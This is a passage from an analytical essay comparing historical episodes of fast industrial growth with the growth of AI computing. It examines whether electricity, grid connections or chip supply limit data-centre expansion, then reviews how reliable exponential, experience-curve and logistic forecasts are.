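| American military aircraft | 2,100 a year (1939) | 96,000 a year (1944) | 11 months |
| American primary aluminium | 149,000 t (1939) | 835,000 t (1943) | 1.6 years |
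| Chinese steel | 128 Mt (2000) | 822 Mt (2013) | 4.9 years |
| Chinese electricity | 1,360 TWh (2000) | 5,430 TWh (2013) | 6.5 years |
| World solar electricity | 256 TWh (2015) | 2,778 TWh (2025) | 2.9 years |

**British coal and iron.** Londoners already heated their homes with coal in 1700, so the growth of the nineteenth century did not start from a tiny base. Steam engines pumped water out of deeper mines, canals and railways carried the coal away, and factories, ships and ironworks burned it. Mine owners expanded output mainly by hiring. Britain had about 1.1 million miners in 1913, and output per miner had changed little for decades. (What happens when production no longer depends on hiring people is a separate question.)

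Iron grew twice as fast as coal because ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, which is made from coal. Charcoal had tied the supply of iron to the growth of trees. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), the historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal of 1850 with firewood would have required more land than England and Wales contain. Both industries drew workers from farming, but they raised total output by supplying energy and metal that Britain could not have obtained by reallocating its existing resources. British coal output took slightly longer to double than world electricity generation takes today.

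**Early electrification.** Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in New York in 1882. Twenty years later, the United States still generated only about as much electricity as a single large power station does now. Bigger steam turbines made electricity cheaper, and its use then spread from lamps and trams to factories and homes.

Much of this growth replaced other ways of doing the same work. Electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories in 1899 and nearly 80% in 1929, largely in place of steam engines and water wheels. Total American energy use grew only about 2.5-fold between 1900 and 1930, doubling roughly every 23 years. Electrification also raised productivity, but only after a long delay. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) explains that factory owners at first put one large electric motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old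 shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, changes that mostly had to wait for new factories.

**Aircraft in the Second World War.** American aircraft production doubled every 11 months for five years. This is the only episode in the table that matches the recent growth of AI computing. The number of aircraft understates the growth in output, because a four-engined bomber of 1944 weighed many times as much as a trainer of 1939.

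Growth started from a small base and drew enormous resources away from other uses. The government ordered carmakers to stop producing for civilians, and passenger car output fell from nearly 4 million in 1941 to 139 in 1943. Cement production halved between 1942 and 1944 as construction wound down. The aircraft industry employed about 2 million people at its peak.

Growth was slower further back in the supply chain. Production of aluminium, the main material of airframes, doubled every 1.6 years. Steel production rose from 48 Mt in 1939 to 81 Mt in 1944, a rate of doubling every six and a half years. Most of the increase came from furnaces that had stood idle in the Depression. Steelworks ran at about 65% of capacity in 1939 and 95% in 1944, while capacity grew by only about 15%. The country could increase aircraft production 45-fold, though not all production, because aircraft initially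 needed only a small share of its metal, labour and machine tools.

New factories took time, even with an almost unlimited budget. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and reached a rate of one bomber an hour in 1944. The growth ended when wartime orders stopped. American smelters made less than half as much aluminium in 1946 as in 1943 and did not regain the wartime peak until 1952.

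**Chinese steel and electricity.** China is the best precedent for fast growth in heavy industry at large scale. It already made 15% of the world's steel in 2000, so its growth of about 15% a year over the next 13 years was not due to a small base. The increase of almost 700 Mt was 86% of the growth in world steel production over that period. Other countries' output also rose a little, so China had not simply taken over their production.

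A vast building programme drove this growth. People moved to cities, local governments built housing, roads and railways, and exports grew after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Investment rose from about a third of the economy to nearly half, and farming's share of employment fell from 50% to 31%, so the boom moved savings and workers from other uses into work that produced far more. Power companies built coal-fired stations quickly enough to quadruple electricity generation.

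China could also copy mature technology and buy equipment and raw materials abroad, advantages that the world as a whole lacks. In 2024 it still imported 1,238 Mt of iron ore, 73% of world iron ore imports, according to worldsteel. A world economy growing at 15% a year would have to expand its own mines at that pace.

Chinese steel output stopped growing when the country needed fewer new buildings. Steel demand there fell 6.9% in 2025 as the property market continued to shrink, according to the OECD, and production fell to 961 Mt. India's output grew 10% that year, but from a sixth of China's level, so the increase could not offset China's decline.

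The world generated about 1 TWh of solar electricity in 2000. Generation then doubled about every two years until 2015 and has doubled about every three years since. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that generation grew 30% in 2025, the fastest rate in eight years, despite the much larger base. Panels became cheap as factories, mostly in China, made more of them. Installers can put them up in months.

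Builders added a record 647 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember* (2026). Capacity measures output in full sunshine, so the increase in generation was much smaller. It was 636 TWh, an average of 73 gigawatts over the year, which is more than twice the power that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

Solar is now large enough to affect total growth. An industry's contribution to total growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share at the start of the year. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, so growth of 30% added 2.1 percentage points to the growth of world electricity supply, most of that year's increase. Its share of total energy supply is much smaller, so the same growth added only about 0.4 points there. If solar had a 20% share of electricity and still grew 30% a year, it would add six points to electricity growth.

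So far, solar has changed where electricity comes from more than how fast the supply grows. Electricity demand grew at about its usual rate in 2025, while fossil fuel generation fell 0.2%, making it only the fifth year this century without an increase. Outside the power sector, new energy sources have mostly added to the old ones. Oil, coal, gas, nuclear and renewable energy all reached record levels in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new* (2026).

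Electric cars are a clearer case of replacement. Their sales rose from about 1.2 million in 2017 to more than 20 million in 2025, doubling about every two years. Yet the world made fewer motor vehicles of all kinds in 2024 than in 2017.

### Why energy transitions have taken decades

The energy researcher Vaclav Smil has long argued that the world cannot change its main energy sources quickly. In *The Long Slow Rise of Solar and Wind* (2014), he compared how long each new fuel took to grow from 5% of world energy supply to 25%. Coal took 35 years from about 1840, oil took 40 years from about 1915, and natural gas took 55 years from about 1930. Transitions did not get faster as technology improved, probably because each new fuel had to reach the same share of a much larger total.

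Part of the explanation is how long equipment lasts. Suppose power stations last 40 years and every station built from now on uses a new technology. If total capacity is constant, one station in forty retires each year, and the new technology takes 20 years to reach half of capacity. If capacity has long been growing 3% a year, it takes about 14 years, because builders are adding stations as well as replacing them. At 10% growth, it takes about seven years.

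Slow transitions are therefore partly a result of slow growth, so the historical record may be a poor guide to a period when energy supply grows much faster. But faster growth also requires more construction. Builders would have to add about 10% of existing capacity every year at 10% growth, compared with 4% at 3% growth and 2.5% at zero growth.

Building networks adds further delay. Oil needed wells, refineries, pipelines, tankers and filling stations before motorists could use it, and investors were reluctant to pay for one part until the others existed. Solar power can use the existing grid, but the consultancy Kearney warns in its foreword to the Energy Institute's review that grids and storage are not expanding as fast as generation. Mines take even longer to develop. The IEA found in 2021 that large mines opened in the previous decade had taken more than 16 years on average to go from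 discovery to first production.

Smil's critics reply that he generalises from the slowest cases. Benjamin Sovacool (2016), in *How long will it take?*, collected examples of fast change. France went from about 8% nuclear electricity in 1974 to about 65% in 1985. Natural gas rose from roughly 5% of Dutch energy supply in 1965 to about half in 1971, after the discovery of a giant gas field at Groningen. Indonesia's government moved tens of millions of households from kerosene stoves to bottled gas in a few years. Governments planned and pushed through all three changes, whereas no government directed the worldwide spread of coal and oil.

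Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, objected that many of Sovacool's examples measure transitions from too late a date. French engineers, for instance, had already spent decades on nuclear research and could license an American reactor design. Small countries and late adopters also move faster because others have already developed the technology and, often, the industry that supplies it. The Netherlands could switch to gas in a few years, but its energy use was around 1% of the world's. Smil accepts that such national transitions happen but denies that they show how fast the whole world can switch.

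A better argument for faster change is that technologies made in small units tend to spread faster and become cheaper sooner than large, custom-built plants, as Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) found in *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization*. Solar panels are made in factories, so a faulty design sets its maker back months instead of a decade. Batteries have the same advantage and may reduce solar power's main weakness, its dependence on daylight. Ember estimates that battery costs fell 45% in 2025 and that the batteries installed that year could shift 14% of the new solar generation from midday to other hours.

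The evidence since Smil wrote supports the critics on electricity but not yet on total energy. Solar's share of world electricity rose from about 1% to 8.7% in ten years. Its share of total energy supply is only 1.7% by the Energy Institute's count, or about 4% if solar electricity is counted as the amount of fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. By either measure, solar alone is still below the 5% share at which Smil began timing.

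Nuclear power's history shows that such rapid early growth may not continue. Nuclear grew from about 3% of world electricity in 1973 to about 17% in 1990, a faster rise in percentage points than solar's so far. Construction then slowed as costs rose and public opposition grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Nuclear's share is now 8.8%, almost the same as solar's. Solar is unlikely to slow for the same reasons, because it is getting cheaper and its projects are small, but limited grid capacity, limited land or the falling value of additional midday power could slow it.

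The debate is mostly about shares, which can change quickly even if the total does not grow. France's nuclear programme replaced oil-fired power stations as well as meeting new demand. China's boom is therefore better evidence than the French or Dutch transitions of how fast total physical output can grow, even though China's steelworks and coal-fired power stations used old technology.

### Counting light instead of fuel

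As the comparison of electric lamps showed, energy statistics don't measure improvements in the service people get from energy. Lighting has the longest record of such improvements, because researchers can measure light in lumens whether it comes from a candle or a diode.

A tallow candle gives about 0.1 lumens for each watt of heat in the fuel it burns. Gas lamps were not much better at first, and the big gains came from electric light. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006), in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, reconstructed the price and use of light in the United Kingdom. After correcting for inflation, a given amount of light cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. The country used 25,000 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, so consumption doubled every 14 years on average.

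The energy used for lighting grew far less. If British lamps gave an average of 50 lumens per watt in 2000, against 0.1 for candles in 1800, efficiency had improved 500-fold. Energy use for light then rose only fifty-fold, because

growth in light = growth in energy × growth in efficiency

and 25,000 is 50 × 500. Fifty-fold growth over 200 years is a doubling every 35 years, close to the long-run rate for world energy. (The calculation ignores losses in power stations, which would reduce the efficiency gain and raise the growth in energy.)

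Earlier gains in efficiency did not reduce the energy used for lighting, because people responded to cheaper light by using much more of it, in streets, offices and rooms that had been dark. This response is weakening in rich countries, where most people already have as much light as they want, and the switch to light-emitting diodes (LEDs) has cut the electricity used for lighting. LEDs also spread quickly, from a small fraction of household lamp sales in the early 2010s to about half ten years later, partly because ordinary bulbs burn out after about a year of regular use and so are replaced much sooner than equipment in power stations.

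Lighting resembles computing in this respect, since most of the growth in both services came from getting more out of each joule. Few other uses of energy have offered gains of that size. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a comparable gasoline car, according to Ember's contribution to the Energy Institute's review, which is a large improvement by the standards of transport and a tiny one by the standards of light. Materials have changed even less. Stronger steel lets carmakers use perhaps a quarter less metal for the same part, so a correction for quality would alter the growth of steel only slightly. (How much further efficiency can rise before physics intervenes differs from one process to another.)

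The same contribution to the review estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat. Eliminating all of that waste would triple the useful energy from the same supply. This is impossible, but it gives a rough ceiling on gains from efficiency. Useful energy has grown about 2.7% a year over the past half-century, a rate at which tripling takes 41 years, while AI computing capacity triples in 14 months at its recent pace.

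## Is electricity or chip supply now holding computing back?

AI companies' fast-growing computing depends on a power system that grows about 3% a year. Epoch AI estimates the power of the world's AI data centres at 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is close to the peak demand of New York State and well above that of the Netherlands. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the chips' own draw at over 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for everything else on the site.

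Capacity in gigawatts is the most power that equipment can draw at one moment, while terawatt-hours measure the electricity it uses over a year. One gigawatt running continuously uses 8.76 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours used worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*.

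Data centres' capacity and electricity use can grow at very different rates. The most advanced AI sites more than tripled their capacity in 18 months, according to satellite tracking by the IEA, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose only 50% in 2025. Operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often reserve a larger grid connection than they need at first.

### Projections to 2030

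Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about 3% of the world's total, and that AI-focused data centres would use three times as much as in 2025. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

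If electricity use triples in five years, as the IEA projects, it grows about 25% a year. If computing efficiency also keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, AI computing can grow only about 1.7-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from nine months to 15. Even with those efficiency gains, computing that kept growing 2.5-fold a year would need 18 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. So if the IEA's projection is right, either computing growth will slow considerably or efficiency will improve faster than chip specifications have so far.

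Forecasts of data-centre electricity use in the United States, where most AI data centres are, differ by a factor of two. American data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares an IEA projection of 426 terawatt-hours for 2030 with a range of 383 to 793 from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. EPRI starts from announced construction projects, and Mytton warns that many of these claims on power, land and equipment never turn into consumption. In 2025 Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, a level that EPRI and Epoch AI thought possible by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems.

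### A check on the growth rates

Records for the largest single site allow a rough check on how much computing growth depends on power. While the computing record tracked by Epoch AI has doubled every seven months, the record for the power capacity of computing equipment at one site has doubled every ten, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. As yearly factors:

computing: 2^(12/7) = 3.3

power: 2^(12/10) = 2.3

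computing per watt: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.4

The result matches the 40% yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading AI chips. Older data give nearly the same figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and finds that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months. Epoch AI found that their power needs doubled every 13 months, so performance per watt rose about 30% a year.

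The match is weaker evidence than it looks. As with OpenAI's figures, Epoch AI derives most sites' computing capacity from their power capacity, so the method itself produces part of the match. The computing trend is also based on only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, computing growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Dividing by the growth in power gives anything from no efficiency gain to a 2.2-fold gain a year. Also, the site with the most computing isn't always the one with the most power.

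On the central estimates, more power accounted for about 70% of the growth in record computing, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better efficiency accounted for the other 30%. Builders of the largest sites therefore need more than twice as much power each year to stay on trend. The record is about to fall behind that trend, because Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, the current record-holder, until the second half of 2027. Two larger projects should then bring the record back to its earlier path. The world total can keep growing in the meantime as companies finish smaller sites.

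### Electricity as the tightest limit

The most direct case for an electricity shortage is *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its main evidence is that developers choosing a site care more about how soon they can get power than about its price or the cost of land. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait can be seven years. CSIS calls access to advanced chips a secondary concern, because the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already owned.

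The paper also explains how a country can run short of electricity while it keeps building power stations. American generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318 gigawatts, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts on 95% of nuclear capacity at such times, 84% of coal, 78% of gas, 34% of onshore wind and 13% of solar. By those weights, replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about 6.5 gigawatts of solar. CSIS applies them to the whole country and finds that effective capacity has stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen, which drew little notice while demand was flat.

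The paper projects that more than 80 gigawatts of data-centre capacity will come online by 2030 and use over 800 terawatt-hours a year, but 80 gigawatts running continuously would use only 701 terawatt-hours. Either the capacity figure leaves out cooling and other overheads or the consumption figure is too high. The paper also applies PJM's weights, and other regions have different weather. The shortage reflects a lack of time more than a physical inability to build, since American companies installed over 220 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2001 and 2005.

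### Grid connections and equipment

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that power is the bottleneck because of the process for joining the grid, not because the United States is short of electricity. Before a new power station or data centre can connect, the grid operator simulates its effect at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. The median wait for a power station to connect rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

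Applying for a grid connection costs little and operators process requests in order, so developers file speculative ones, sometimes several for the same project. Applicants have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to repeat its studies of projects further back in the queue, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now pay for. In October 2025, data centres seeking connections in Texas had a combined demand of 143.5 gigawatts, although the state's main grid had never carried more than 85.9 gigawatts. Most of those projects will probably never be built. The problem extends beyond the United States. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of generation, storage and large consumers stuck in queues worldwide. It estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible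 connection rules could admit up to 1,600 gigawatts of this in the near term.

CSIS and Works in Progress disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because CSIS looks at the hours of peak demand and Works in Progress looks at the rest of the year. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the Texas grid was unused half the time. A data centre that can switch to its own generators for a few hours could use that idle capacity without any new power stations. A data centre that needs full power from the grid at every hour requires new capacity. In that case the evidence favours CSIS, because PJM failed to buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand.

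Equipment causes delays even after a project reaches the front of the queue. Manufacturers wind large transformers by hand to each customer's order, as Kahn explains in *The Bottleneck You Can't Code Your Way Out Of*. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, blames such hardware for the delay or cancellation of nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity planned for 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, rejects that claim.

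### Power at a price

Epoch AI took the opposite view in December 2025. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues argued that power is expensive but obtainable, and less of a bottleneck than people think. This was a change of emphasis. Earlier that year, Epoch AI had expected power to constrain AI supercomputers by 2030 while chips and capital remained available, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That warning concerned the largest individual machines, though, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI has worked through an example that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites.

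A company that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own electricity. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centres, about 20 gigawatts of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, forecasts that by 2028 on-site power will supply more than half of the American data centres added each year.

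On-site gas plants will power only about 3 gigawatts of American computing equipment by the end of 2026. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030, far below the 75 gigawatts on order. Part of the gap is spare capacity. A site without a grid connection needs 30% to 70% more generation than its demand to run reliably, so 75 gigawatts of equipment would provide 44 to 58 gigawatts of usable supply. The rest of the gap presumably comes from orders placed after the IEA's estimate and from projects that will be late or fail. Holbrook and colleagues report trouble with permits, pipelines and labour, and a second-hand market in turbines from failed projects is emerging.

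Companies can shorten the wait for power by spending more, sometimes on unusual arrangements. For Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Tennessee and the power station just across the state line in Mississippi, where turbines could run as temporary units for up to 12 months without an air permit. This evidence fits Epoch AI's position better than it fits a strict shortage, at least for companies with enough cash.

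### Chips, memory and packaging

If buyers can get power by paying for it, chip supply may limit computing first. An AI chip contains a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers mount on a common base in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip. The IEA reports that high-bandwidth memory became scarce around the start of 2026 and expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

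Chipmakers depend in turn on scarce tools. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and it shipped about 50 a year between 2023 and 2025.

Demand for AI computing is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given AI model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens (fragments of text) that AI services process grows about tenfold. The comparison is loose, since many of those tokens come from small, cheap models. It also doesn't show whether power or chips are short, because a shortage of either would leave customers waiting.

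China offers a better test, since it has plenty of electricity and limited access to the best chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the technology analyst Rui Ma toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there regarded energy as a solved problem. Yet Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The comparison shows that abundant power adds little computing capacity without good chips, although one site doesn't represent a country and American export controls cause much of China's chip shortage.

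Inventories and prices would help show whether power or chips are the tighter limit. If power were, unused chips would pile up and their prices would fall, whereas if chips were, data centres with power would stand partly empty. CSIS described unused chips in 2025. Mytton notes that by 2026 Amazon was reporting that one generation of its AI chips had largely sold out and that customers had reserved nearly all of the next. That suggests chips were the tighter limit, although buyers who fear a shortage may order early and wait for power later. The delay between a chip's sale and its first use would be more direct evidence, but Epoch AI has to assume that delay, usually at three months.

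The tightest limit on computing has probably changed more than once. Energy Daily reported in 2025 that heavy spending had eased an initial chip shortage just as companies ran into a lack of power. Memory then became scarce. The IEA's November outlook lists grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. On present evidence, chip supply limits the world's total computing more than power does, while power largely determines where and how soon companies can install chips.

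### Lead times

| Item | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | 12 to 18 months | Kahn |
| Gas power station, excluding the wait for turbines | As little as a year | CSIS |
| Gas power station, with turbines ordered in 2025 | About five years | CSIS |
| Large transformer | 2.5 years on average | Kahn |
| Large transformer | Four to five years | NYU DRI |
| Grid connection for a power station | 55 months (median, 2023) | Works in Progress |
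| High-voltage line | Five to ten years | Energy Daily |
| Advanced chip factory | About 3.5 years | TSMC's first factory in Arizona |

Epoch AI (2025) found that a complete gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build, so it can be ready well before a new power line or chip factory. The two transformer figures probably refer to different sizes, since the largest units take longest. TSMC started building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It builds faster in Taiwan, but a factory there still takes about two years.

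Long lead times are a bigger problem when demand grows quickly. A utility whose demand grows 3% a year needs 16% more capacity in five years, and a small error in that forecast does little harm. If AI's power needs grow 1.8-fold a year, a buyer must order 3.2 times today's capacity for delivery in two years, or 18 times for delivery in five. Few suppliers will expand based on such a forecast, because they would be left with idle factories if it were wrong. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Second and Ho (2025) expect lengthening lead times to slow the growth of computing. The argument applies to both chip factories and turbines.

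### Outbidding other users

AI companies can afford scarce power because it costs little compared with what they earn from computing. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid power plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion, while selling AI services from that equipment can bring in $100 billion a year.

That revenue is about $11 for each kilowatt-hour the equipment uses. This is a high estimate, and the company must also pay for chips and for the computing it uses to train models. But a tenth of it would still be $1.14 per kilowatt-hour, seven times the 16 cents that American households pay on average. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of metal. If that kilogram sells for $3, the smelter earns 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, which must also cover ore and workers. If power cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the smelter would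 close, but the AI company would hardly need to change its plans.

Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts of supply and can't add any for several years. A new data centre needs one gigawatt, and its operator will pay almost any price for it. The price rises until other users together cut their use by one gigawatt. Computing's share of the region's power (f in the identity that links computing to power) has risen from zero to 10%, but total supply (P) is still 10 gigawatts, and output of metal or chemicals may have fallen.

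Prices ration electricity less effectively in actual markets because most households pay a fixed rate, so they have no extra financial reason to cut back in a shortage. Works in Progress calculates that the electricity for one dryer load can cost up to $20 on the wholesale market while the household pays 64 cents. Customers pay the cost later through their bills. In PJM's 2025 auction, suppliers paid $14.7 billion to secure future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before.

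Regulators also limit how much power a rich buyer can take. In May 2026 Texas approved an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data centre. If the grid operator calls for it, the data centre must cut its consumption or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

High prices eventually attract new supply, and total energy then grows. Owners of old coal plants are keeping them open longer, and the number of manufacturers with large orders for on-site data-centre power rose from 12 to 22 in a year. But until turbine factories expand, an AI company that outbids a utility for a turbine only changes who gets it, without adding to the world's supply.

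How soon AI would have to take electricity from others depends on the growth of supply. The IEA expects world consumption to rise 3.6% in 2026, or by about 1,030 terawatt-hours, enough to run 118 gigawatts continuously. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold, AI adds 24 gigawatts in 2026, 42 in 2027, 75 in 2028 and 134 in 2029. By then it would absorb nearly all the growth in the world's electricity, even if supply grew 3.8% a year, the rate the IEA forecasts for 2027. (This assumes that AI equipment always runs at full power, which overstates its use.)

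The United States would reach that point much sooner. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American consumption will grow close to 2% a year to 2030. On a base of about 4,000 terawatt-hours, that is enough for 9 more gigawatts each year, less than half of what AI would add worldwide in 2026.

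## How are such trends extrapolated, and how reliable are the methods?

The estimate that AI could absorb nearly all the growth in the world's electricity by 2029 depends on computing continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year. Forecasters usually get such a figure by fitting a simple curve to past data and extending it. Most use exponential growth, the experience curve or the logistic curve. Researchers have tested the first two extensively on technology costs. They have tested forecasts of production volumes much less, and with worse results.

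### Constant exponential growth

The simplest forecast extends a constant growth rate:

y(t) = y(0) × e^(μt)

Here y is a cost or a quantity, t is time in years and μ (mu) is the continuous growth rate, which is negative when a cost falls. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year, so for the cost of a given amount of computing, μ is −ln 1.49, or about −0.40. At that rate, computing that costs $100 today will cost $100 × e^(−0.40 × 5), or about $14, in five years.

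Researchers often call this a generalised Moore's law. Time is its only input, so the forecast doesn't depend on how many factories chipmakers build.

### The experience curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aircraft falls as a manufacturer builds more of them. The experience curve, also called Wright's law, generalises his finding:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

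Experience curves relate a technology's cost to its cumulative production, the total ever made. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−w), where w sets the speed of improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cuts the price by 23%, and four doublings reduce the price of a $100 module to $35.

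In practice this often gives the same forecast as exponential growth. If cumulative production grows at a continuous rate r, it is proportional to e^(rt), and

cost ∝ (e^(rt))^(−w) = e^(−wrt)

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls as a power law of cumulative production, with exponent w, and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, then cost falls at the constant rate w × r. For solar modules, w was 0.38 and r was 0.318, which gives 0.121, the rate at which their price actually fell.

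Cumulative production usually grows smoothly even when yearly production doesn't, because one good or bad year changes the total very little. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used for primary aluminium, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was about 26 percentage points for yearly production and 4 for cumulative production.

The two methods give different forecasts when the growth of production changes. Suppose spending on AI chips stops rising. If performance per dollar still improves 49% a year, a dollar buys 7.3 times as much computing after five years. Under an experience curve, improvement slows because cumulative production grows more slowly. Recent growth rates imply that the exponent w is about ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5, or 0.44. With level spending, performance per dollar then rises by a factor of (1 + 0.52t)^0.77 after t years, or 2.7 after five years. These figures are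 only illustrative because the value of w comes from about three years of data.

The experience curve is the better guide in such a case only if production actually causes costs to fall. Lower costs can also raise production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues also cite evidence that costs in some fields fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. The Second World War is a better test because government orders, rather than low prices, drove weapons output. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, attributed the wartime fall in American production costs about equally to experience and to a trend that continued regardless of output. A similar split for AI chips would put the five-year gain somewhere between 2.7 and 7.3.

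### The logistic curve

Neither of these curves includes a limit to growth. The logistic curve does:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In a logistic curve, L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the year in which the quantity reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), where y is the current quantity. A quantity at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, and one at half its ceiling grows at half its original rate.

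The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 with k = 0.3, for two different ceilings and for no ceiling at all.

| Year | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 80 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 15 | 17 | 43 | 90 |
| 20 | 19 | 67 | 403 |

After three years, the curves with ceilings of 20 and 80 are only 5% apart. That difference is too small to detect in data as uncertain as Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales.

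Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this is a general problem. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate, k, but very little about the ceiling, L. Even perfect early data cannot reveal the ceiling if a technology grows at full speed until it is halfway there and only then slows down. This can happen when a product's first buyers are enthusiasts and its later buyers are not, because sales to enthusiasts don't show how many other people will buy it.

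Fitted curves also tend to level off too soon. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, which grows with noise in the data, and advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. The bias helps explain why analysts have so often predicted that oil production was about to peak.

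The problem is smaller when the forecaster knows the ceiling. For example, computing cannot use more than 100% of the world's electricity. But a share can stop rising long before it reaches 100%, as nuclear power's share of electricity generation did.

### Tests on costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) is the broadest comparison of formulas. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Starting from different past years, they fitted each formula to the data available by then and forecast the cost in every later year of the record. They scored the errors in logarithms, so a forecast of twice the true cost counted as badly as a forecast of half.

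The experience curve did best, with exponential decline close behind, and the statistical evidence for ranking one above the other was borderline. A formula based only on the current year's production, which represents economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. One that combined yearly and cumulative production did worse at long horizons. Another combined cumulative production with time. Its extra variables mainly helped it fit noise, so it matched past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

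The technology mattered much more than the formula. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

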